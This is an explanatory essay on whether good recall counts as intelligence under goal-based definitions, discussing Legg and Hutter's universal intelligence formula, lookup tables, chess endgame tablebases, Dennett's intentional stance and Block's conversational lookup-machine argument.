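# Does good recall count as intelligence if intelligence means achieving goals?

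## What the question asks: recall, knowledge and goals

Many definitions of intelligence, especially those from research on artificial intelligence (AI), equate it with the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situation. Recall, or retrieving stored information, is hard to classify under such definitions. A quiz champion might know thousands of facts but be stuck when a problem has no stored answer, while someone who knows few facts might be good at solving unfamiliar problems. People would not ordinarily call the champion intelligent just for having memorised a great deal. But memorised facts do help people achieve goals, such as winning a quiz or, for a pharmacist, avoiding a dangerous combination of drugs.

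Under a goal-directed definition, which of the two people is more intelligent depends on the goals and situations that count. The champion is more intelligent on quiz night, but the problem-solver probably is when they have both missed the last train in a town where neither speaks the language. The problem-solver should do better across a wide mix of situations, unless the champion has facts about most of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns and adapts quickly, but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid.

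The same contrast is sharper in machines. The essay *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* points out that Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, would be helpless if dropped in a lake or expected to find its own electricity. But neither Watson nor a human champion relies on recall alone, because both have to work out what a clue means before they can use any stored fact.

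### Recall, memorisation, knowledge and generalisation

A child learns that 7 × 8 is 56 and, separately, that 7 × 9 is 63. This is memorisation, which means storing particular answers or facts one by one, so that the store grows with the number of cases it covers. Recall is retrieving something from that store, as when a teacher asks for 7 × 8 and the child remembers that it is 56. Generalisation is responding correctly to a case outside the store, as when the child later learns long multiplication and works out that 34 × 182 is 6,188, a product they haven't seen before.

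Knowledge is the broadest of these terms. It includes both the memorised products and the method of long multiplication, provided that the child can use them, for instance to find the price of eight tickets at £7 each. Legg and Hutter would call information "data" rather than knowledge unless someone can use it effectively. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) is stricter, and says a system "knows" a domain only if a description of fixed length can keep producing new correct answers without limit. If the description gets longer as the number of answers grows, the system is memorising. By this definition, a child who has memorised only the times table does not know multiplication, although in ordinary English the child does know that 7 × 8 is 56.

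Generalisation also involves recall, since nobody can do long multiplication without remembering the steps. So "recall alone" has to mean, more narrowly, that the stored item is already the answer and is used unchanged.

The extreme case of recall alone is a lookup table, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes as "a list of inputs matched with appropriate outputs". A pupil using a times table, for example, can find 7 × 8 without multiplying, by reading the number where row 7 meets column 8. A table for the numbers up to ten has 100 entries and one for the numbers up to a thousand has a million, but the rules of long multiplication stay the same length. Choi argues that because there are infinitely many numbers, no finite book could list the answer to every multiplication question, so a book that could answer them all would have to contain a method.

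*Representation in large language models* points out that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, meaning any finite pairing of inputs with outputs, that a more sophisticated process can carry out. So a child's answers to a fixed list of test questions cannot show whether the child multiplied or memorized the answers. To tell, the examiner has to ask something that is not on the list or find out how the child arrives at the answers.

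### Definitions that refer to goals

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six candidates, including IQ scores, reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and judges them partly by how close they stay to ordinary use of the word. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Several of them mention memory or knowledge. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon proposed "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which comes about as close as any to saying that having knowledge is enough. The American Heritage Dictionary's definition, "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", requires using knowledge as well as having it.

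David Wechsler, the psychologist whose intelligence tests became standard, connected intelligence to goals. He described it as a global concept involving a person's ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Thinking rationally concerns how a person gets results, so a table of correct actions probably would not meet that requirement. Even so, Wechsler's test for adults has parts on general knowledge and vocabulary, where good recall earns points.

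John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The definition does not mention rational thought. The word "computational" presumably excludes strength and money, which also help people achieve goals, but it is less clear whether looking something up is the relevant kind of computation. McCarthy thought memory was a poor sign of intelligence in machines, because repeating a long string of digits goes along with other intellectual abilities in children but is trivial for a very limited computer. He wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory but lacked the intellectual mechanisms that nobody yet understood well enough to program. He also treated intelligence as a matter of degree, and was willing to call programs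 "somewhat intelligent" if they performed impressively using well-understood mechanisms. Lookup is a very well-understood mechanism, so a very successful lookup program might count as "somewhat intelligent", though only barely.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition of intelligence requires more than achieving goals. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) defines "successful intelligence" as "the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's sociocultural context". People with this ability make the most of their strengths and correct or compensate for their weaknesses in order to adapt to, shape and select environments, through a combination of analytical, creative and practical abilities. Sternberg complains that conventional tests measure mainly memory and analysis. He says memory is necessary for all three kinds of thinking, "but it is far from sufficient".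 *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) adds that an intelligent person also formulates goals and strives for them. A lookup table doesn't formulate goals, so it fails to meet this later definition however good its answers are.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". Recall can do well or badly by this definition, since an enormous lookup table may answer instantly but take up an absurd amount of storage.

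Other AI researchers in the Legg and Hutter collection define intelligence mainly as success at goals. Ben Goertzel defines it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". David Fogel would call any system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". James Albus says the system must act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and he defines the appropriate action as the one that raises the system's probability of success.

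Most of these AI definitions deliberately leave out the inner process. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, dismissed the dictionary and psychological definitions as "mere black boxes containing human parts", and argued that a good definition should separate form from function. A test for flight that required a machine to be indistinguishable from a bird would be little help to someone building an aeroplane. But a definition that leaves out how a system succeeds also leaves out whether the system worked out its answers or remembered them.

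### "Achieve goals" and "a wide range of environments"

Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in their collection of definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into a definition that other writers on AI now often quote: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them, and "environments" covers all kinds of situations, tasks and problems. They also formalized the definition as a measure called universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's success over all computable environments.

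The definition requires an agent to achieve goals and to do so in a wide range of environments. Recall may meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Someone who has memorised a railway timetable can use it to catch the right train each morning, which achieves a goal by recall. But the memorised times become useless if the railway issues a new timetable or the traveller moves to another city.

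The second part alone doesn't rule recall out, because a range can be wide without containing anything unforeseen. Someone who had memorised every railway timetable in the world, along with every future revision, would succeed over a very wide range purely by remembering. Legg and Hutter's commentary in *Universal Intelligence* makes their one-sentence definition much less favourable to recall than it is when read alone. They write that intelligence is "not the ability to deal with a fully known environment", since the definitions they started from put so much weight on learning and adaptation. They add that being able to handle a difficult problem at once is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence".

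### Three cases of recall alone

Whether good recall counts as intelligence also depends on what the store of knowledge is connected to. Under a goal-directed definition, a store that nobody consults, such as a locked library, has achieved nothing. Legg and Hutter argue that a library's apparent knowledge is not sufficient by itself to make it intelligent, because it must be possible to use that knowledge effectively for some purpose. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

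An encyclopaedia or a searchable database helps to achieve goals when it answers a query, but those goals seem to be the reader's. Whether it has any of its own depends on what it means to have a goal. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from reward, considered this problem in connection with McCarthy's definition and borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, a system has a goal when an observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanism. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. By this standard an encyclopaedia hardly has a goal, because there is little to gain from describing it as trying to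 inform anyone. A quiz champion plainly does have one, so recalling a fact can be the champion's own success, while an encyclopaedia that supplies the same fact is a tool its reader uses.

The hardest case is a machine that acts on stored answers. A machine could play noughts and crosses from a table that lists a best move for every position it can face. It would never lose, and it would have a goal by Sutton's standard, but all it would do is look up moves. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the table would no longer list good moves, so the machine succeeds only in one narrow environment. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020) would not count it as intelligent, because intelligence there includes the ability to learn suitable techniques for achieving goals in an "ever-varying world". It describes a fully pre-programmed factory robot as "flexible,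 accurate, and consistent but not intelligent". Legg and Hutter's sentence does not mention learning, so by its wording the machine falls short only because its range is small. A far larger table that guided action across thousands of different tasks would not have that limitation.

### The main views

People who accept that intelligence has to do with goals can still disagree about whether such a table is intelligent. On the performance view, intelligence is success at goals across many environments, however it is achieved. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) bases its own definition on producing new examples of a concept, but it is close to this view in holding that systems relying heavily on memorisation "can still qualify as intelligent". The objection from mechanism is that intelligence depends on the internal process behind the behaviour, so a machine that converses by lookup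 alone, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, is not intelligent however well it talks. On the efficiency view, intelligence is success relative to the resources spent. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* gives the example of a gift of ten billion dollars, which would help someone achieve more goals without making that person more intelligent. The novelty view restricts intelligence to success at, or fast learning of, tasks for which the agent was not prepared, in the spirit of the psychologist W. V. Bingham's phrase "to solve new problems". On the component view, intelligence is made up of several abilities, including knowledge and memory. These may count as the "crystallised" intelligence that psychologists distinguish from "fluid" reasoning, or as parts of a longer list, like that of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which has ten core components and includes the recall of stories,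 films and exact wording.

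## The view that only performance counts

On the performance view, recall counts as intelligence exactly to the extent that it achieves goals. For example, one pharmacist reads a prescription and remembers that two of the drugs on it are dangerous together. A second pharmacist, given the same prescription, has never come across this pair but works out the danger from how each drug acts. Both refuse to fill the prescription, and their patients are safe. The performance view holds that they showed equal intelligence in this case because they were equally successful.

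The second pharmacist probably seems cleverer, and the performance view can explain this without giving recall a lower status. Someone who can reason about drugs can spot dangerous prescriptions that nobody has warned them about, including ones for drugs that came out last month. The first pharmacist will miss these if memory is all they have. So people who call the second pharmacist more intelligent may just be predicting that they will succeed more often. If the first pharmacist had memorised every dangerous combination, including those involving drugs released next year, patients would have no reason to prefer the second.

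Legg and Hutter argue along these lines when they discuss definitions that list mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. They treat intelligence as the effect of these abilities, and add that abilities humans lack could also produce it. Some of these lists include memory. The psychologist D. K. Simonton, whose definition is one of the ten they based their own on, includes "memory and retrieval" among the capacities that help a person thrive in any environment. If retrieval produced as much success as reasoning, a definition based on effects would give no reason to rank it lower.

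There is also a practical reason to ignore the inner process. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue that a definition should allow "black-box" testing, where the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a machine by objecting that humans don't think that way. They define skill at a task as reliably choosing the best outputs across all possible inputs, and point out that for a small enough task a lookup table can do this every time "without any other intelligence whatsoever". But they consider skill only part of intelligence, which also includes learning and reasoning. So someone who judges systems only by their inputs and outputs can still think that a lookup table falls short, depending on what the tests are.

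### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter define the tests exactly in their formal measure, universal intelligence. In each test, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends actions, such as "left" or "right", and the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. An examiner can set any specific goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, by choosing an environment that rewards it. Building the goal into the agent instead would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language.

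Their example is a game with two coins. On each turn the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. With heavily biased coins another guess may be better, and an agent could discover this by counting the results.

Formally, the agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies how the agent arrives at its action. The agent could be an algorithm or, in their words, "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". It could also be a table that lists an action for every possible history.

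### From one environment to all of them

The agent's success in a single environment is V(π, μ), the total reward it can expect there from the first turn onwards. This total depends on how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Suppose one agent gets 0.9 a turn immediately, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then gets 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it in the long run. Legg and Hutter build the weighting into each environment's rewards and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. If an environment gives most of its reward early, an agent that already knows what to do has a large advantage over one that has to find out.

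There are infinitely many environments, so the measure can't give them all the same weight, and it gives simpler ones more. An environment's complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)).

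The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes be wrong, but it does well on average if simple environments count for more.

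Multiplying the agent's success in each environment by the weight of that environment, and adding up the results, gives its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so a practical test could only approximate it.

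The weights also limit how much an agent can gain by knowing exceptions. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note if the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive by luck. A player who had memorised the exception would also survive, and would deserve a high V in this game. But a game where "Yes" always pays has a shorter description than one where it pays except on round thirteen, so knowing the exception adds relatively little to Υ.

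### A worked example

Suppose there are only four environments, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits and weights of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The first observation is a colour that reveals which environment the agent is in. One agent has memorised the right actions for the 5-bit environment and earns no reward in the others. A second has memorised nothing but learns as it goes, and earns a reward of 0.6 in every environment because it loses some while finding out what works. A third has a table of the right actions for all four.

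| Agent | V in the four environments | Υ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised only the last | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.031 |
| Learner | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.281 |
| Complete table | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.469 |

The learner scores nine times as much as the agent with one memorised environment. But the complete table beats the learner, and no agent could beat the table, since V can't be more than 1 in any environment.

Between these extremes, an agent's score depends on which environments it has memorised. An agent that has memorised the first and last scores 0.25 + 0.03125, exactly the learner's score. Memorising the first two gives 0.375, which beats the learner. Memorising the last three but not the first, which is the simplest, gives only 0.219.

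These comparisons depend on the weights, which depend on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. If a different language made the complexities 5, 4, 3 and 1, the agent that had memorised only the last environment would score 0.5 and the learner 0.431. Legg and Hutter admit that such a change can alter the ranking of agents, though they expect it to make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

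Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further. They also think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to combine these goals and environments into one score. For any formula that gives a precise number, they say, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. This would undermine the ranking of the learner against someone who has memorised half the answers, since each does better in some environments. The complete table would still rank above the learner however the environments are weighted, because it does better in every one.

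### Deep Blue and an agent that remembers what paid off

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a very simple learning agent. The simple agent keeps a table of each observation, the action it took in response and how much reward followed. When an observation comes up again, the agent usually repeats the action with the best record. One time in ten it acts at random, which lets it discover better actions.

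They rank this agent above Deep Blue. Deep Blue's V is very high in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. If a game gave a reward for pressing the left of two buttons, the simple agent would soon press it nearly every time, while Deep Blue could not use the pattern. They argue for this ranking from the formula rather than calculating it, because nobody can compute either score. Giving chess most of the weight would reverse the ranking, but it is hard to see why anyone would weight a general measure that way.

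Recall does well in this comparison. Deep Blue chose its moves mostly by searching through possible continuations, while the simple agent does little except consult its records. Unlike a system given a memorised answer sheet, the agent fills in the records itself, so it can start with none and still build up a useful store in a new environment.

A longer memory raises the score further. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for doing something different from last time, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The simple agent never learns this, because its table doesn't include its own previous action, but an agent whose table covers the last two turns does. Memory of immediate rewards isn't enough for another of the paper's environments, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives nothing, but the ride down on the next turn gives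 about five times as much as two turns of rest. Both agents mostly stay at the bottom, because they pick whichever action has given the highest reward on the next turn. To do better, an agent has to add up the rewards it expects over two turns, which takes a little planning as well as recall.

### What a library lacks

Henmon defined intelligence as knowledge possessed. In reply, Legg and Hutter object to calling a library intelligent because, they argue, knowledge must be usable for some purpose. They raise the same question about the internet, and suggest that Henmon's definition may reflect a time before computers with vast storage. But they agree with Henmon that an agent may have to know a great deal to perform well in some environments.

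The formula supports their objection. A library on its own is at best an agent that always does nothing. It would score slightly above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but a building full of blank paper would get the same score. The books affect the score only when someone uses them. A librarian with the library would score higher than the same librarian without it, and on the performance view the books can get credit for at most that difference.

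The librarian adds a way of finding the relevant item and turning it into an action. An agent that acts on what it recalls always needs something like this. In the example with four environments, the complete table succeeds because the first observation shows which set of answers applies. Without the colour, the agent would still have all the right answers, but it would have to guess which to use. A pharmacist who has memorised a thousand dangerous combinations has to notice that a prescription contains one of them and then act, for example by phoning the doctor.

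The selection takes more work when new situations match the stored ones less closely. The prescription might give a brand name where the pharmacist learned the chemical name, list the drugs in a different order, or be in terrible handwriting. A pharmacist who still recognises the combination is responding correctly to something they haven't stored in that form, which already takes a little generalisation. So recall is nearly enough only where situations recur in exactly the same form, or where a simple procedure can convert them to that form. This rarely happens in ordinary life, but it does in board games.

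### Perfect chess by lookup

Chess programs play some endgames by looking up positions in an endgame tablebase. This database covers positions with only a few pieces left on the board and records whether each one is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. First it lists all the positions where one side is in checkmate. Then it finds the positions where a player can move into one of these, and then the positions where every move the opponent has leads to one of those. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, the smaller tables have to be built first.

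Complete endgame tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and cover about 420 trillion positions. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, puts the number of legal positions with eight pieces at about 38,000 trillion, about 90 times as many. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas therefore started with a useful part of them. Their tables, which Lichess put online in 2025, cover positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These are only 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, but about half of the ones that players actually reach. The files take up about 69 terabytes.

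Lichess described full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". A post on a chess programming forum, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, describes a program that can build eight-piece tables on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and estimates that the largest files would be about 5 terabytes each. The full set is unfinished as of 2026. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, so a table for the whole game is far from feasible.

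No human can match the tables in the positions they cover. The ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov led to what became one of the most famous endings ever played. It took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move, bishop to h1, would have saved the draw for Black. A simple lookup in the new tables confirms this.

Even so, the tables store distances rather than moves. For a winning position, the distance is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, looks up the position each one leads to and compares the results. The Lichess server also predicts which side is winning before the lookup, because a wrong prediction requires a second lookup. So the program does some computation when it's used, but the same short routine works for all 500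 trillion positions, and it seems unlikely to be the source of the skill.

The tables give no answer for positions they don't cover, such as those with one piece too many or those where a player can still castle. Their distances also don't account for the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of the wins they list would be draws in a tournament. Like the table for noughts and crosses, they would be useless after a change in the rules until the builders had computed everything again.

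On the performance view, a tablebase program succeeds perfectly, but only in a tiny range of environments, so its universal intelligence is very low for the same reason as Deep Blue's. Its use of lookup does not affect the score, because a program that worked out the same moves from scratch would score the same.

### Whether a store has goals

Defining intelligence as achieving goals also requires something that has the goals. Sutton's standard, which compares how useful it is to look at a system's outcomes and at its mechanism, is based on Dennett's work on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to use physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the stove. The second is to rely on its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to go off at the set time. The third, which Dennett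 calls the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. This works for people and most animals, and also for a chess computer, which will avoid taking a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

One worry is that this makes everything an agent. Dennett considers a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Dennett thinks the lectern doesn't qualify because talking about its desires adds no predictive power. The same seems true of a locked library and of the tablebase files on their hard drives.

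By Dennett's test, however, a program that plays from those files does have a goal, at least during the game. Someone who has never seen the stored distances can still predict that the program will win any winning position, whatever the opponent tries, and could not easily get that prediction by following disk reads. But the goal comes from the routine that chooses the moves, because a routine that always chose the worst move could use the same files to lose. Since the files suit both goals equally well, neither goal belongs to them.

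In Matuschak's summary of Sutton's essay, having a goal is a property of the relationship between an observer and an object, not of the object itself. This is awkward if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, because a machine might stop being intelligent once somebody understood how it worked. Dennett rejects this view. He argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are objective. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real fact, that many different movements would have placed the same order for shares. Similarly, an engineer who traced every disk read in the tablebase program would miss that all the opponent's defences end in the same result.

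Applying Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require settling any of this, because the environment supplies the goal as reward. A searchable database would score well in an environment that rewarded correct answers, even if nobody found it useful to think of the database as wanting anything. The formula therefore gives more credit to stores of information than Dennett's test does. Both give the tablebase program some credit, but they can give different results for an encyclopaedia that answers questions.

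### Fully known environments

The formula also gives recall more credit than Legg and Hutter's prose does. Their prose excludes dealing with a fully known environment and attributes immediate success to experience, but V counts reward from the first turn. In the coin game with biased coins, an agent that already knows the bias wins more than one that has to discover it, so it gets a higher V. In the example with four environments, an agent that knows all of them completely gets the highest possible score. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier paper, words the exclusion slightly differently. It says that intelligence is not the ability to deal with "one fixed and known environment", which leaves it unclear whether an agent that knows a great many environments would count as intelligent.

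The real sum covers infinitely many environments, including every computable one, but even this range doesn't rule out success by lookup. Nobody could know all the environments in advance, so any high-scoring agent that people could build would probably have to learn. The formula doesn't guarantee this, however. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments must carry nearly all the weight. The total reward in each of these is also at most 1, so nearly all of it arrives within some finite number of turns. The signals come from finite sets, so there are only finitely many possible histories of that length. A finite table could therefore list what the best possible agent would do after each history, and it would score almost as high as that agent. The table would be absurdly large, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

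A better defence is that such a table would behave as if it were learning. Each row corresponds to a whole history, so the row for the first toss might contain the guess "one", while the row for ten tosses that mostly came up two heads contains "two". To an observer, the table would seem to notice the bias and adapt. If learning just means doing better after experience, the table learns, and much of the conflict between the prose and the formula disappears. Some of it remains because, in the prose, intelligence also deals with possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated", and whoever filled in the table would have had to anticipate them all.

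The same problem comes up in Legg and Hutter's plans for a practical test. They suggest running an agent through environments in order of program length, starting with the shortest, and say the tester would need to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't "cheat" by learning the order. Resetting would erase what the agent had learned during the test, but not a table it had from the start.

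When they address this question directly, in reply to Block, they follow the formula and say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table. So their remark about known environments is probably best read as a reason to test agents in a wide range of environments, not as a further condition for intelligence. To make it a condition, they would have to subtract what the agent already knew, and the formula doesn't do that.

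## The objection from mechanism: a machine that only looks up answers

The machine that Legg and Hutter were discussing holds a conversation without working anything out. Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies as well as on how good they are. Philosophers now often call the machine "Blockhead". Block gave the first thorough analysis of it, but the idea is older. According to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), McCarthy mentioned it in passing in 1956. That year he and Claude Shannon wrote that a definition of thinking for machines has to consider how a machine comes up with its replies.

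Block starts with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends partly on the judge, and people are easy to fool. One early program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so a remark about someone's father got a stock question about fathers. The programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a stricter definition that doesn't rely on a judge, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

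Block argues that this definition is wrong because it counts anything with that capacity as intelligent. A machine could have the capacity just by looking up every reply, and such a machine would not be intelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He is therefore denying that the machine belongs on a scale like universal intelligence, rather than giving it a low score.

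### How the machine holds a conversation

Two people can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of conversations they could have is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team listing every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

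Suppose the judge types "Do you like gardening?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with this question, picks one at random and types its second line, perhaps "Only when it's dry". The judge then asks "What do you grow?" The machine now keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each remark and a branch for everything the judge might say next.

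An unexpected question doesn't help the judge, because the team has prepared for every question. The machine may be unable to answer questions about this morning's news, but so would an intelligent person who had spent years on a desert island. McDermott points out that the table also has to store timings, since the judge would be suspicious if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 instantly. The judges also must not compare notes, or they might notice that she gives the same replies to anyone who types the same things.

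A machine with a bigger table could pass a test of any fixed length, so the one-hour limit is not essential. The machine could also do more than type. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could have limited resolution, like a camera that records a grid of black and white dots. Such a being could receive only finitely many sequences of sights and sounds in a given time, so a robot could look up every movement in a table of those sequences.

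The robot is a harder case for the performance view than the original machine, which can only converse. That machine might get a modest score for universal intelligence, as Deep Blue does, although a judge could give it sums, riddles and chess problems. The robot would do as well as a person in every situation a person could face.

### Why Block says the machine isn't intelligent

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. He is bound to get either two draws or a win and a loss, an excellent result against such opponents, without thinking about chess. Anyone who finds out how he did it will stop taking the games as evidence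 of his intelligence. Block thinks the ordinary concept of intelligence already works this way, so he is not giving the word a new meaning.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not strictly because it copies. In a footnote, he says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and there were nobody to copy. He says little about what kind of processing would be enough, except that it needs a certain "richness", perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving. In his view, a counterexample doesn't require a fuller account. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, it would be wrong even if nobody had a better one.

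This also lets Block avoid saying that only human-like minds are intelligent. If Martians behaved as we do but thought in a very different way, he would still call them intelligent. His argument rules out only one kind of process. But it doesn't settle cases in between, such as the pharmacist who has to recognise a brand name before remembering that the drug is dangerous.

Block judges people with good memories less harshly than the machine. He imagines someone with a photographic memory who learns a huge stock of replies written by brilliant philosophers, and can then hold a brilliant philosophical conversation. This person does have thought or reason, since deciding to memorise replies in order to seem clever requires some, but the brilliance of the conversation comes from the philosophers. So on the mechanism view, a person who recalls answers may well be intelligent, but the quality of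 the answers is poor evidence of how intelligent they are.

### How big the table would be

Choi calculates how large the lookup table would be for a very short conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible strings of 100 words. A table with a reply for each would have 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom could store a whole entry, the table would need about 10^320 universes.

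Most of those strings are nonsense, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. Block supposes that only 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense, but if the two sides type 100 sentences between them in an hour, there are still 10^1500 possible conversations. McDermott allows longer messages and about 50 exchanges, and estimates that the tree would have about 10^17,500 points at which the machine has to reply.

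Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation the largest possible table could handle. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, speech carries roughly 17 bits a second. A conversation of t seconds therefore has about 2^(17t) possible versions, and each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. Shieber generously assumes that a store the size of the universe could hold one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atom. Such a store could handle about 37 seconds of conversation, and only 0.6 seconds more if the universe were ten times older. Signals also have to cross the store in time for the machine to reply, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could handle less than six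 seconds.

René Descartes made a similar point in the seventeenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test. He argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that in practice it could never have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. He called reason, by contrast, "a universal instrument".

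Block suggests that a smaller table might be enough if the programmers added some tricks. McDermott objects that these tricks would amount to ordinary AI programming. Suppose the judge gives the name Pradeep and warns Aunt Bertha that a question about it will come later. The full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A programmer could replace these branches with one rule that stores the name and repeats it when asked. But the rule would also work for names nobody had listed, which is generalisation, so the machine would no longer rely on recall alone.

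### Why physical impossibility doesn't settle the question

A claim about the nature of intelligence has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Suppose someone defines a careful driver as one who never has an accident. A reckless driver who was lucky for fifty years would be a counterexample, even if that much luck is so improbable that no such driver will ever exist. Block's machine is meant to be the same kind of counterexample. He adds that the limits on storage come from physics, not from anything about thought. If matter could be divided without limit, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and people in such a world might think exactly as they do in ours.

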